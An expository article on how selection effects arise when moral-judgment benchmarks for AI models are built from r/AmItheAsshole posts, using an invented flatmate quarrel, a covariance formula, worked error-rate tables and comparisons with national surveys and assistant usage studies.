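# Selection effects in AI benchmarks scraped from engagement-driven platforms

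## How forum posts become test items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each item is a text given to the model, usually with a reference answer that counts as correct. The score measures how often, or how closely, the model's answers match the reference answers. Creating items is simple enough for arithmetic, but for moral judgment and personal advice, someone has to find realistic situations, and then someone has to say what the right answers are.

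Many researchers find both on public forums, above all on r/AmItheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Reddit is an engagement-driven platform, a site that ranks or rewards posts by the votes, comments or views they attract. These posts, which were not written as test material, reach a benchmark through a series of decisions by posters, moderators, readers and researchers. Each decision makes some quarrels more likely to be included than others.

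### From trolley problems to forum posts

Early tests of moral judgment in language models borrowed their material from psychology and political science. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes how researchers gave models questionnaires on moral values and vignettes based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Such material is cheap and easy to score, but *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) lists weaknesses found in earlier work. Models do not answer multiple-choice questions reliably, and their answers change with the wording of the prompt. Short, simple scenarios bear little resemblance to practical use, and it is unclear whether a model's questionnaire answers predict how it will respond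 to a long and untidy story.

Philosophers also criticized the stock dilemmas. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) object that trolley cases ask for judgments on situations nobody has met, that people in a laboratory adjust their answers to the experimenter, and that the cases state the moral problem in advance, although working out what it is can be much of the work. Forum posts describe conflicts far more common than allocating kidneys, such as an argument over the office fridge, and include details like who bought the milk and what was said last time.

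Forum posts also come with many free labels. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their verdicts. Its 2,159 participants each received £1.95 for a session of about fourteen minutes, in which they judged two of 135 dilemmas and filled in some questionnaires. Reddit users had already left 54,827 verdicts on the same dilemmas. At the experiment's rate, that many first judgments would have cost about £53,000.

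These are good reasons to prefer forum posts to trolley problems, but weaker reasons to treat the posts as a fair sample of everyday life, because it is easy to be more realistic than a trolley problem. Although no psychologist is watching the person who posts, several thousand readers may be, and they could also affect what the person writes.

### The forum and its verdicts

The forum began with a quarrel about air conditioning, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025), which draws on an interview with the forum's founder, the photographer Marc Beaulac. In 2013 Beaulac worked long hours in an office where he had to wear a suit. When a colleague who came in less often arrived dressed for the beach and said it was too cold, he told her to put on a sweater and left the cooling on. He wanted to know whether he had behaved badly and tried several times to ask on r/AskReddit,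 Reddit's general question forum, but the moderators rejected every attempt, so he started his own forum. He learned only later that r/amiwrong, a forum for the same purpose, was already two years old at the time.

Reddit named r/AmItheAsshole its most-viewed community in 2022. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has more than 22 million subscribers. Chen and colleagues report 2.8 million visitors a week, which is a better measure of how many people read it.

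A post has a title beginning with "AITA" (am I the asshole) or "WIBTA" (would I be the asshole) and then the poster's account of what happened, typically about 400 words long. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reprint one in which a woman's eighteen-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks her to go into a shop and buy her an emergency contraceptive. The woman refuses because she thinks her sister ought to learn to talk to strangers, then wonders whether she was wrong. Readers reply with comments that each include one of five codes.

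| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one |
| INFO | More information needed | Open |

Readers also vote on one another's comments, and after 18 hours a bot attaches the forum's verdict to the post. Nguyen and colleagues, like Sachdeva and van Nuenen, write that the verdict is the code in the highest-scoring comment. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, write that the bot adds up the upvotes of all comments with the same code. If one NTA comment has 900 votes and two YTA comments have 500 each, the poster is not at fault under the first method but is at fault under the second. The first account seems likelier because Nguyen and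 colleagues cite the forum's own FAQ for the process. If so, the "community verdict" that many researchers take as a reference answer is the code on one popular comment.

The forum's rules, as Reagle recorded them in 2024, excluded stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence. Under the same rules, moderators would remove any post that asked for advice, even if it also asked for judgment. Moderators introduced the topic bans as the forum grew, so a test set of posts from 2013 to 2020 and one of posts from 2025 may have been selected under different rules.

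### One quarrel on its way to a benchmark

Nora and Tom, two invented flatmates, have an ordinary quarrel. Tom works late and runs the washing machine at eleven at night, and Nora gets up at five. She asks him to stop, he says he has no other time to do it, and they are short with each other for two days.

Most events like this end with Tom buying a drying rack or Nora buying earplugs, and leave no record.

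The quarrel can become a test item only if Nora writes it up. She must know the forum, write in English (the language of an estimated 97 percent of Reddit's posts and comments), be willing to write several hundred words about the washing machine, and want a ruling on it. Those who do post often have a particular reason. WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* describes a man called Carson, whose parents gave him a phone case when they had bought someone else a car. He did not really believe he was in the wrong. He wanted to vent and to hear that his parents had behaved badly. Nora is more tired than wronged, and she may well just complain to a friend.

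If Nora does write a post, moderators then decide whether it stays up. She mostly wants to know how to get Tom to do his washing earlier, but the rules require moderators to remove a post that asks that. She can save it by asking instead whether she was wrong to complain. The post might also have broken the ban on revenge stories if she had unplugged the machine mid-cycle to get even, or the ban on romance if Tom were her boyfriend. Too little conflict can also count against a post. In 2019 Beaulac opened a more relaxed offshoot, r/AmItheButtface, and its welcome text invites people whose problem does not have enough conflict in it. Moderators may not apply these rules evenly. The Daily Dot reported in 2019 that 18 part-time volunteers were reviewing 850 threads a day, or about 47 each.

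The ban on advice may change the wording of posts more than their substance. Reagle counts r/AmItheAsshole as an advice forum despite its rules, because a person who asks for an outside view of a quarrel is asking how to understand it, and because commenters nearly always add a recommendation. This is a fair description of the forum, but a test item usually keeps the post and the verdict and drops the recommendations.

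Nora's post then competes for readers with everything else posted that day, under a ranking that favours whatever draws votes. Readers who open it must also leave a verdict that the bot can count. Goglia and colleagues found in 6,366 threads that, on average, about half of the comments in a thread contain no verdict code, and the bot ignores comments with a misspelled code or several different ones. A researcher who wants a solid count of verdicts therefore has far fewer posts to choose from than the forum's size suggests. Of the 102,998 posts Chen and colleagues examined, only 9,998 had at least 50 top-level comments with a usable verdict. If Nora's post did reach that many readers, they would probably split between NTA and NAH, since two people with incompatible working hours have not obviously wronged each other.

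A researcher then scrapes the post, downloading it by program along with thousands of others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used posts from October 2022 to March 2023, the latest they could get that, as far as they knew, the models had not seen in training. In April 2023 Reddit restricted the interface through which programs read the site. For a later study, the two researchers used posts from the first three months of 2025. Limiting the dates should bias a sample little, because quarrels differ little from month to month. Deletions could bias it more, since a scrape made months later will contain too few posts by people who come off badly if those people are more likely to delete them.

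Researchers then filter the scraped posts, using criteria that differ from one dataset to the next, such as a minimum length, a minimum score, or a limit on which verdicts count. If Nora told her story in 900 characters, it would fail the 1,000-character minimum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva set. The share of posts removed also varies widely. Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept 10,826 of 13,205 posts, while Russo and colleagues kept 1,618 of 22,451.

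The remaining posts become test items, and this last step can alter the quarrels they describe. Russo and colleagues had a language model retell every post without the forum's jargon, so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise the source. Chen and colleagues merged the codes into two classes, with NAH and NTA together as "not at fault". Under that scheme, Nora's quarrel, in which perhaps nobody did anything wrong, would have the same answer as one in which only the flatmate was at fault.

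The researcher then puts the item to the model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave each model the full text of the post and the forum's own definitions of the five verdicts, and asked it for one verdict and a paragraph of reasons. The simplest score from such a set-up is the share of items on which the model's verdict equals the forum's. Russo and colleagues wanted to keep the disagreement among readers, so they used a different measure. For each dilemma they took the share of human commenters who found the poster's behaviour acceptable, p(human), asked the model as many times as there were human judgments, and took the share of its replies that said the same, p(model). The error on that dilemma is the distance between the two:

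Δ = |p(human) − p(model)|

If 60 percent of commenters side with Nora and the model does so in 90 percent of its replies, Δ is 0.30. Under the simple score, the same model would most likely get full marks, because it usually sides with the majority. Both scores compare the model with the opinions of this forum's readers about a post that had already made it through the earlier selection.

### Test sets with this origin

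Scruples, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), is an early dataset built from the forum. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also lists ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), among the benchmarks that use its posts. Other datasets and tests drawn from the forum include the posts collected by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, the Moral Dilemma Dataset of Russo and colleagues, and ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng and colleagues of whether assistants side too readily with their users. SUITE, which appears in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses the forum's discussions to test individualized reasoning. Chen and colleagues made MoralMoments for an experiment on people, but its items could also be used to test models. Reddit also has forums where people ask outright for help, including r/Advice for problems of any sort,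 r/getdisciplined for habits and self-control, and r/AskDocs for medical questions. Their posts are closer in form to what people type to an assistant, but they come without a verdict, so test builders have to find reference answers elsewhere.

An assistant might do well on a thousand items of this kind, but its score may not predict how well it answers people who never post. Nora, for example, has never posted anything, and she asks the assistant on her phone how to bring the subject up with Tom.

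## What a selection effect is and when it distorts a score

A test of advice should measure how well models handle requests like Nora's question about Tom. A benchmark's target population is the full set of such requests or situations. A selection effect is a difference between the test set and that population that arises because some cases were more likely than others to be included. Few test builders rule this out by design. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, reports that 27.0 percent relied on convenience sampling, which means using items that were already available, and 17.1 percent used random or stratified sampling. Researchers then usually report the average score over all items. As Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), this treats the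 items as a random sample of real use, which they generally are not.

How much harm this does to a given score depends on a single quantity, and two lines of algebra are enough to find it.

### The formula

Let x stand for a case, such as the quarrel over the washing machine, and p(x) for how common cases of that kind are in the target population. The selection weight w(x) is the relative chance that such a case ends up in the test set. For Nora's quarrel it is the chance that she writes it up, times the chance that moderators leave the post standing, times the chance that enough readers judge it, times the chance that it passes the researcher's filters. Each chance applies only to cases that got through the step before. A large test set will then contain cases in the proportions

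q(x) = p(x)w(x) / E[w]

where E means the average over the target population. Dividing by E[w] makes the proportions add up to one.

Now let f(x) be the thing the benchmark measures, for instance the model's chance of giving a wrong verdict on x. The error in the score is the average of f over the test set minus its average over the target population:

E_q[f] − E[f] = E[wf] / E[w] − E[f]

= (E[wf] − E[w]E[f]) / E[w] = Cov(w, f) / E[w]

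Cov(w, f) is the covariance of w and f. It is positive if cases with a higher chance of inclusion tend to have a higher f, negative if they tend to have a lower f, and zero if chance of inclusion and f have no linear relation. Skew therefore distorts an average only when a case's chance of inclusion is related to how the model behaves on it.

The result is old in survey statistics. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derives it for any finite dataset, replacing w with 1 for "recorded" or 0 for "not recorded". He traces it to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross. The version with probabilities is familiar from work on people who do not answer questionnaires, and *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) cites Bethlehem (1988) for it.

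The error depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If every quarrel were a thousand times less likely to reach the forum, the covariance and E[w] would both shrink a thousandfold and the error would stay the same. A test set is therefore not biased merely because few quarrels get into it. Weights of exactly zero are a more serious problem. If moderators removed every story about romance, the test set would contain no such quarrels, and Li (2026) notes in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that reweighting the remaining cases cannot make up for their absence.

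### Two models and two mixes of cases

Suppose each case is either clear or ambiguous, and two hypothetical models make errors at the rates in the first two columns below. Clear cases make up 90 percent of the test set but 30 percent of users' requests.

| | Errors on clear cases | Errors on ambiguous cases | Errors on the test set | Errors on users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 13% | 31% |
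| Model B | 15% | 25% | 16% | 22% |

Model A does better than the other model on the test set but worse in use, only because the proportion of clear cases differs. The models are the same in both settings, and every reference answer is correct. The two models would score equally if 75 percent of cases were clear.

For a population with 30 percent clear cases to produce a test set with 90 percent, a clear case must be 21 times as likely as an ambiguous one to be included. Because the weight is a product over the four steps, it would reach about 21 if a clear case were a little over twice as likely as an ambiguous one to survive each step. Setting w to 21 for clear cases and 1 for ambiguous ones gives E[w] = 7 and, for model A, Cov(w, f) = −1.26. The error is −1.26 / 7, or minus 18 percentage points, which is the difference between 31 and 13. For model B it is minus 6 points, so the test set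 makes both models look better than they are, but the error is three times as large for model A.

Some real models have opposite strengths within one benchmark. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models that answered multiple-choice questions from the same task. One scored about 30 points higher than the other on questions where the correct answer was A, but about 35 points lower where it was C. Changing how often each letter is correct could therefore change which model scores higher overall.

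But reversals seem to be uncommon unless the models' scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of each benchmark's items that showed little bias toward any model family. Of all comparisons between models from different families, 2.5 to 4.2 percent reversed. Among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other, 30.9 to 47.1 percent reversed in four of the five benchmarks, well above the rate when the halves were chosen at random. They kept the mix of topics and difficulty constant, so this was a milder change than a move from 90 to 30 percent clear cases.

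Li tested a harsher selection. A benchmark in which models fill in missing links between word meanings left out 71,094 of the 112,199 meanings in its source. When Li put them back as possible answers, only one of 15 comparisons between models reversed, and only on one of two accuracy measures. Evidently, leaving out most of a population can have little effect on a ranking, at least in a field far from moral advice.

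### Heavy skew that changes nothing

Suppose quarrels about weddings are fifty times as likely to enter a test set as quarrels about washing machines. The set will not represent the quarrels people usually have. But if a model errs on 20 percent of each kind, its error rate on the set is still 20 percent, because the covariance between a quarrel's chance of selection and the model's error is zero. An argument against a benchmark therefore needs evidence both that forum posts are unusual and that models behave differently on the unusual cases.

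A test set can also rank models correctly when its error rates are wrong. If a third model made five more errors per hundred than model A on both clear and ambiguous cases, its error rate would be 18 percent on the test set and 36 percent in use. Both models' error rates are 18 points too low on the test set, but the five-point gap between them is correct.

Two skews can also cancel. If a test set has too few ambiguous posts, which lowers the error rate, and too many long ones, which raises it, the average may be right by chance. The next model will probably have different weaknesses, and then the skews won't cancel.

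### Why a bigger test set does not help

Scraping makes large test sets easy to build, and their size reduces random error but not the covariance. An error rate of 13 percent on 10,826 posts, the number Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept, would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12.4 to 13.6 percent, which excludes Model A's 31 percent error rate in use.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large political survey, the estimated correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005, which most people would consider negligible. Meng calculates that with a correlation of that size, answers from one percent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a simple random sample of about 400. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup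 has been stirred.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) ran a similar test on conversations with chatbots. They used a dataset in which users had graded every response, so they could calculate the true average. Then they drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest. The estimate of satisfaction remained wrong as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time. Kawano and colleagues add that nobody can check the selection, or a correction for it, from the labelled items alone. The same is true of a scraped forum, because even ten thousand posts don't show the disputes that people never posted about.

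### Faults that resemble selection

The formula assumes that f(x) is accurate, meaning that an answer the benchmark marks as an error really is one. Meng attaches the same condition. Several other faults can distort a score even when the test set is perfectly representative. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has separate entries for non-random sampling, contamination and disagreement among raters.

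SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows a selection effect almost in isolation. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that one rater's preoccupation with founding dates in Colombia accounts for 2.70 percent of the items, or about 117 questions. All of these may have correct reference answers, but there are far more of them than one would expect in a fair sample of what people want to know. They also make the test's coverage of poorer countries look better than it is.

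Wrong labels are a separate problem from selection effects. If Nora's post left out that Tom had twice offered to do his washing on Saturdays, readers might answer NTA because they were mistaken about what happened. Their verdict would be just as mistaken if a researcher had picked the quarrel at random. Unrepresentative judges may know all the facts and still apply standards that the assistant's users do not share. Contamination means that the item was in the model's training data and the model can recall the verdict, so it would do worse on a new quarrel of the same kind. A dataset artifact is a regularity produced by how a dataset was made, which lets a model score well without the ability being tested.

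Different problems with a benchmark score need different fixes. New reference answers for the same posts would fix wrong labels, and a different panel would fix unrepresentative judges. Fresh posts of the same kind would fix contamination, and removing the cue that gives away the answer would fix an artifact. If the score would still mislead after all these changes, the problem is a selection effect, and the test set needs a different mix of cases.

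Some results fit nearly all of these descriptions. Suppose the verdict is NTA on 85 percent of the posts in a test set, and a model scores about 85 percent by answering NTA almost every time. People who have been wronged may be more eager to post, which would be a selection effect. Readers may say NTA too often because they hear only the poster's side, which would make those labels wrong, or this forum's readers may be unusually lenient judges. The model may also have read the threads in training. Whatever made NTA so common, the test set also has an artifact, because a model can do well by giving that answer without reading the post.

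A researcher could narrow down the cause by testing the model on posts newer than its training data, collecting the other party's account of some of the quarrels, and asking people who have never used the forum to judge the quarrels. If the share of NTA verdicts stayed at 85 percent in all three tests, selection would be the most likely remaining cause. To confirm this, the researcher would still need to know how often people in ordinary quarrels are in the right, which can't be learned from the posts. If they were right half the time, a model that always answered NTA would be correct on half of ordinary quarrels.

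### Selection on two traits at once

Selection can also create a correlation inside a test set that does not exist outside it. This is called Berkson's paradox, after the medical statistician Joseph Berkson.

In a hypothetical set of 400 quarrels, half are dramatic and half are calm. Half of each group are clear and half are ambiguous, so drama and clarity are unrelated. Readers vote for a post if it is exciting or easy to judge, so the 100 calm, ambiguous posts get no votes. Among the other 300, half of the 200 dramatic posts are clear, compared with all 100 calm posts. A researcher who looked only at these 300 would find a correlation of −0.5 between drama and clarity and might conclude that dramatic quarrels are harder to judge.

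Selection can distort conclusions about a model in the same way. Model A errs on 10 percent of clear cases and 40 percent of ambiguous ones, whether or not they are dramatic. Over all 400 quarrels, it errs on 25 percent of both the dramatic and the calm ones. Among those that survive selection, it still errs on 25 percent of the dramatic ones but on only 10 percent of the calm ones. Drama then appears to raise the model's error rate, and a developer might spend months trying to fix a weakness the model does not have.

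Selection on two traits does not always have this result. If moderators removed half of the calm posts regardless of clarity, and a researcher later removed half of the ambiguous posts regardless of drama, the two traits would still be unrelated among the remaining posts. The weight would be one factor for drama times another for clarity, which leaves independent traits independent. The paradox needs a step where the effect of one trait depends on the other, as when drama makes up for a lack of clarity. A ranking by votes could easily be such a step, because readers can add to a post's single total for different reasons.

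### Which claims need a representative sample

People draw several kinds of conclusion from a benchmark, and selection threatens some much more than others.

A claim about a rate, such as "this assistant misjudges 13 percent of quarrels", needs a representative sample or a good correction for an unrepresentative one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates on difficult conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". It uses a roughly representative sample of past conversations to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for that model's difficult cases. An imperfect sample can still be useful. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of misbehaviour from the company's own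 recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, by a factor of 2.44.

Ranking two models correctly doesn't always require a representative sample. If one model does better on every kind of case, it ranks higher whatever the mix. If each model does better on some kinds, the ranking can depend on the mix. For example, if model A's error rate is 5 percentage points lower than model B's on clear cases but 15 points higher on ambiguous ones, a sample with too many clear cases favours model A.

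The risk of distortion is greatest when the models' own failures determine which questions are included. Some benchmark makers drop the questions that most of a panel of models can answer, which makes w depend directly on f for every model on the panel. Li proved that a model's own vote cannot raise its score on the remaining questions. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, being on the panel lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points with a panel of eight and 0.39 points with a panel of 96.

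Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI may have found a related problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they tried to predict whether a new model would produce more or less forbidden content of various kinds than the model before it. They used a uniform sample of prompts from real conversations and a second set from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where the true rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, while the prompts from conversations with misbehaviour did so in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. Thirteen cases are not many, and predictions from the uniform sample were sometimes far off. They underestimated one kind of misbehaviour 21-fold, mainly, the researchers believe, because the simulation did not match real use closely enough. Still, both sets came from the same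 product, so selection probably explains much of the gap between them.

A claim that a behaviour can occur does not need a representative sample. One post is enough to show that an assistant can side with someone who plainly behaved badly, provided the verdict on that post is right. A skewed set may even be better for testing rare behaviours. OpenAI does not expect its representative method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends deliberately difficult tests for those.

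Within-item claims are claims that changing one feature of a case changes the answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions without altering their meaning and measured how the scores moved. A researcher could similarly rewrite Nora's forum post so that Tom narrates the same events. If the model switches to Tom's side, the choice of narrator affected its verdict, regardless of how the post got into the test set.

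However, the average size of such an effect is also a rate, so it depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that changing the narrator flips the verdict on 2 percent of clear cases and 30 percent of ambiguous ones. Verdicts would flip on 4.8 percent of items in a test set where 90 percent of cases are clear, but on 21.6 percent of users' requests if 30 percent of those are clear.

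## The situations people live through and the requests they bring to assistants

A test set made from forum quarrels could misrepresent both the moral situations of daily life and the requests people make to assistants. The moral situations include every dispute like the one between Nora and Tom, whether or not anyone asks for help with it. The requests include everything people type into a chatbot, and most involve no dispute. A researcher who wants to know whether a model judges conduct the way people do needs a fair sample of moral situations, while a company that wants to know how often its assistant gives bad advice needs a fair sample of requests. Forum posts resemble the moral situations much more closely than they resemble the requests.

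### How often daily life turns moral

Psychologists' estimates of how often moral events occur differ by a factor of more than ten. Hofmann and colleagues (2014) prompted people at random moments over several days and asked whether they had done, suffered, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) reports that the participants described such an event in 28.9 percent of episodes, 15.3 percent moral and 13.6 percent immoral. Slightly more than half of the events were good deeds. Someone who has helped a stranger carry a pram has no reason to ask a forum who was at fault, so posts on r/AmItheAsshole mostly cover the immoral events.

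Atari and colleagues suspected that this kind of prompting inflates the count, and they measured moral talk in three ways. They asked 581 people how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the answers averaged 21.5 percent across four versions of the question. Trained students then read transcripts of 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 Americans, who used an app that recorded brief stretches of sound through the day, and found moral content in 4.7 percent of the snippets. The researchers also analysed 111,886 Facebook posts by 3,822 people by computer and found moral content in 2.2 percent.

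Some of the disagreement probably arises because people are poor judges of what they talk about. Repeated questions about morality may also lead people to look for moral events, or to report what they think the researchers hope to hear. The survey estimates were high for other subjects too. One group put food at 22.7 percent of their conversations, careers at 21.0, morality at 17.9, and fashion, the least common of 15 topics, at 8.0. The averages for all 15 topics must add up to at least 157 percent, so people either counted the same conversation under several topics or overestimated many of them.

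But the methods also count different things. Hofmann's episodes include deeds that nobody discussed. A conversation touches on morality if a single remark does, even though most short snippets of it may contain nothing moral. If morality came up in 21.5 percent of conversations and took up 22 percent of the talk in those conversations, people's estimates would be right, but coders would find it in only about 4.7 percent of snippets. Coders may also miss some quarrels. "You said you'd do it on Saturday" could come from a bitter dispute, but a student who had only that line would see no moral content. The recorded people also weren't a cross-section of the country. They came from four convenience samples, one of which consisted of adults recently separated from their spouses. As estimates of how often people face a moral situation, 4.7 percent is probably too low and 28.9 percent may be too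 high.

The Facebook figure suggests that social media posts are not all morally charged, which addresses one simple worry about using forum posts. The Facebook posts contained less moral content than the recorded speech (2.2 versus 4.7 percent), although the gap may partly reflect the method, since a computer coded the posts and people coded the speech. r/AmItheAsshole is full of moral questions because its rules require them, and most other online writing is very different.

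A test of moral judgment is meant to cover only moral situations, so the rarity of moral talk doesn't count against it. The situations on the forum do need to resemble the moral situations people face.

### The forum's dilemmas and a national sample

The best evidence that they do comes from Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They downloaded 509,230 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and kept 369,161, dated April 2018 to July 2021, after removing those with fewer than five comments and doing some further cleaning. Three of them read about 400 posts and listed the kinds of wrong that posters worried about, rather than starting from a theory of morality. After revision, the list had 29 types. Online participants then sorted 5,090 posts by type, and a language model trained on their answers sorted the rest. In a check on six broader themes,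 the model's ratings matched the participants' nearly as well as another human reader's would have, with an average correlation of 0.51 against 0.58.

| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly to someone's behaviour or predicament | 35.7% |
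| Relational omission | Failed to do what the other person wanted or expected | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Rudeness | Been impolite | 21.2% |
| Revelation | Hurt someone by telling the truth | 14.3% |
| Private feeling | Had a feeling they should not have, unknown to others | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Gone back on a commitment | 9.0% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% |
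| Privacy violation | Intruded on someone's privacy | 2.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a post can contain several types. The most common settings were family (21 percent of posts), the office (8.4 percent) and weddings (4.2 percent). About 80 percent of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, most often a friend, a mother or a boyfriend. Nguyen and colleagues sorted about 100,000 posts from the same forum into 47 topics and also found that communication and relationships were the largest. Most of their posts combined at least two topics, such as family and money.

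Reddit's users are younger than the public, and the forum has its own customs, so Yudkin and colleagues also collected dilemmas from people who had not chosen to post anything. They recruited 550 Americans in proportions that matched the census and asked each to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. They discarded 40 answers that were too short or written by ChatGPT, and a separate group of 144 people sorted the remaining 510 into the 29 types.

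The frequencies of the types in the two samples had a correlation of 0.73. Before collecting the data, the researchers had publicly registered a prediction of at least 0.4. Although the list of types was drawn up from forum posts, 98.6 percent of the national accounts fitted at least one type "very well", so few of them can have been of a kind that the forum lacks. The types that forum users condemned most also tended to be the ones that readers of the national accounts rated most wrong, with a correlation of 0.68.

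A test set drawn from r/AmItheAsshole covers much the same range of wrongs that Americans in general worry about, in roughly similar proportions. This is the strongest evidence against the concern about selection, because the two sets of frequencies should have had little in common if people took only very unusual quarrels to the forum.

The match is far from exact, though. A correlation of 0.73 means the forum's frequencies account for a little over half of the variation in the national ones, and with only 29 types, the correlation's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.86. Unintended harm was the most common type in the national sample, while relational transgression was the most common on the forum. Privacy violations appeared in more than 10 percent of the national accounts but 2.3 percent of the forum's posts. Some of that gap may exist because people sorted all the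 national accounts, while a model sorted most of the posts.

Differences of this size would probably not distort a score much. The forum's share of negative verdicts ranged from 23.6 percent for relational omissions to 45.3 percent for cheating. If a tenth of all posts changed from the first type to the second, the overall share would rise by only about two percentage points. A model's error rate could vary more between types than the verdicts do, but the mix of post types does not look like the main problem.

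Yudkin and colleagues compared types of dilemma, but not how intense the dilemmas were, how clearly one side was in the wrong, or how people worded their accounts. Nora's request that Tom stop washing at eleven at night and a bride's insistence that her sister lose weight before the wedding are both what they call relational demands, because each woman expects another person to behave in a certain way. If a forum's disputes were mostly like the bride's and a country's were mostly like Nora's, the two could have the same share of relational demands. The correlation would not reflect the difference, even though a model might handle the two kinds of dispute very differently.

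The national sample also has a selection effect. People asked for one experience that worried them are likely to pick a memorable one, and a row at a funeral is easier to recall than a row about a washing machine. Even if the two samples had been equally intense, that would have shown only that forum posts resemble people's memorable worries. A sample collected by asking about what had just happened, as Hofmann and colleagues did, would be a better baseline for intensity and clarity, because it would probably include many more disputes that people forget within a week.

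### What people ask assistants

Most requests to assistants are about subjects other than the forum's. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), who used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. Three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Users sought information or advice in 49 percent of messages and wanted the model to produce something in 40 percent. The remaining 11 percent were classed as "expressing", which covers reflection and play. About 70 percent of use was unrelated to work. Relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to the forum's subject matter, made up 1.9 percent of messages.

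An article in the Harvard Business Review had come to a very different conclusion, ranking therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI based on posts from Reddit, Quora and similar forums. The two categories don't match exactly, and the most discussed use isn't necessarily the most frequent, but a selection effect probably explains much of the gap. People who post about their chatbot are more likely to describe it consoling them than shortening an email.

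Later figures have not changed the overall picture. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users, with practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still the leading uses and images and other media up to 7.8 percent of messages. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in the work-related share from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably understates business and technical use. Personal quarrels must therefore be an even smaller share of all requests to the company's models than of the messages in this dataset.

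The mix also depends on where the users live. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that expressive use had grown to roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. A separate analysis of each country's conversations found religious questions, translation and ways to earn money online, which a standard list of topics had hidden inside broader categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses public chat logs, found that practical guidance made up 14.7 percent of Australian conversations, compared with 28.8 percent globally. A test set therefore has no single mix of requests to match, although none of these mixes looks much like the forum's.

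Most requests, such as one to translate a letter, do not ask for personal advice, so it is fairer to compare the forum with those that do. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then selected those in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 6 percent, or 37,657 conversations, met these criteria. Of these, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance.

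Ethics was a small domain of its own, sharing the remaining quarter or so of the requests for guidance with personal development, legal matters, parenting and spirituality. Since it ranks below finance, it makes up at most about 11 percent of those requests, and so less than 0.7 percent of all conversations. Relationships make up about 0.7 percent.

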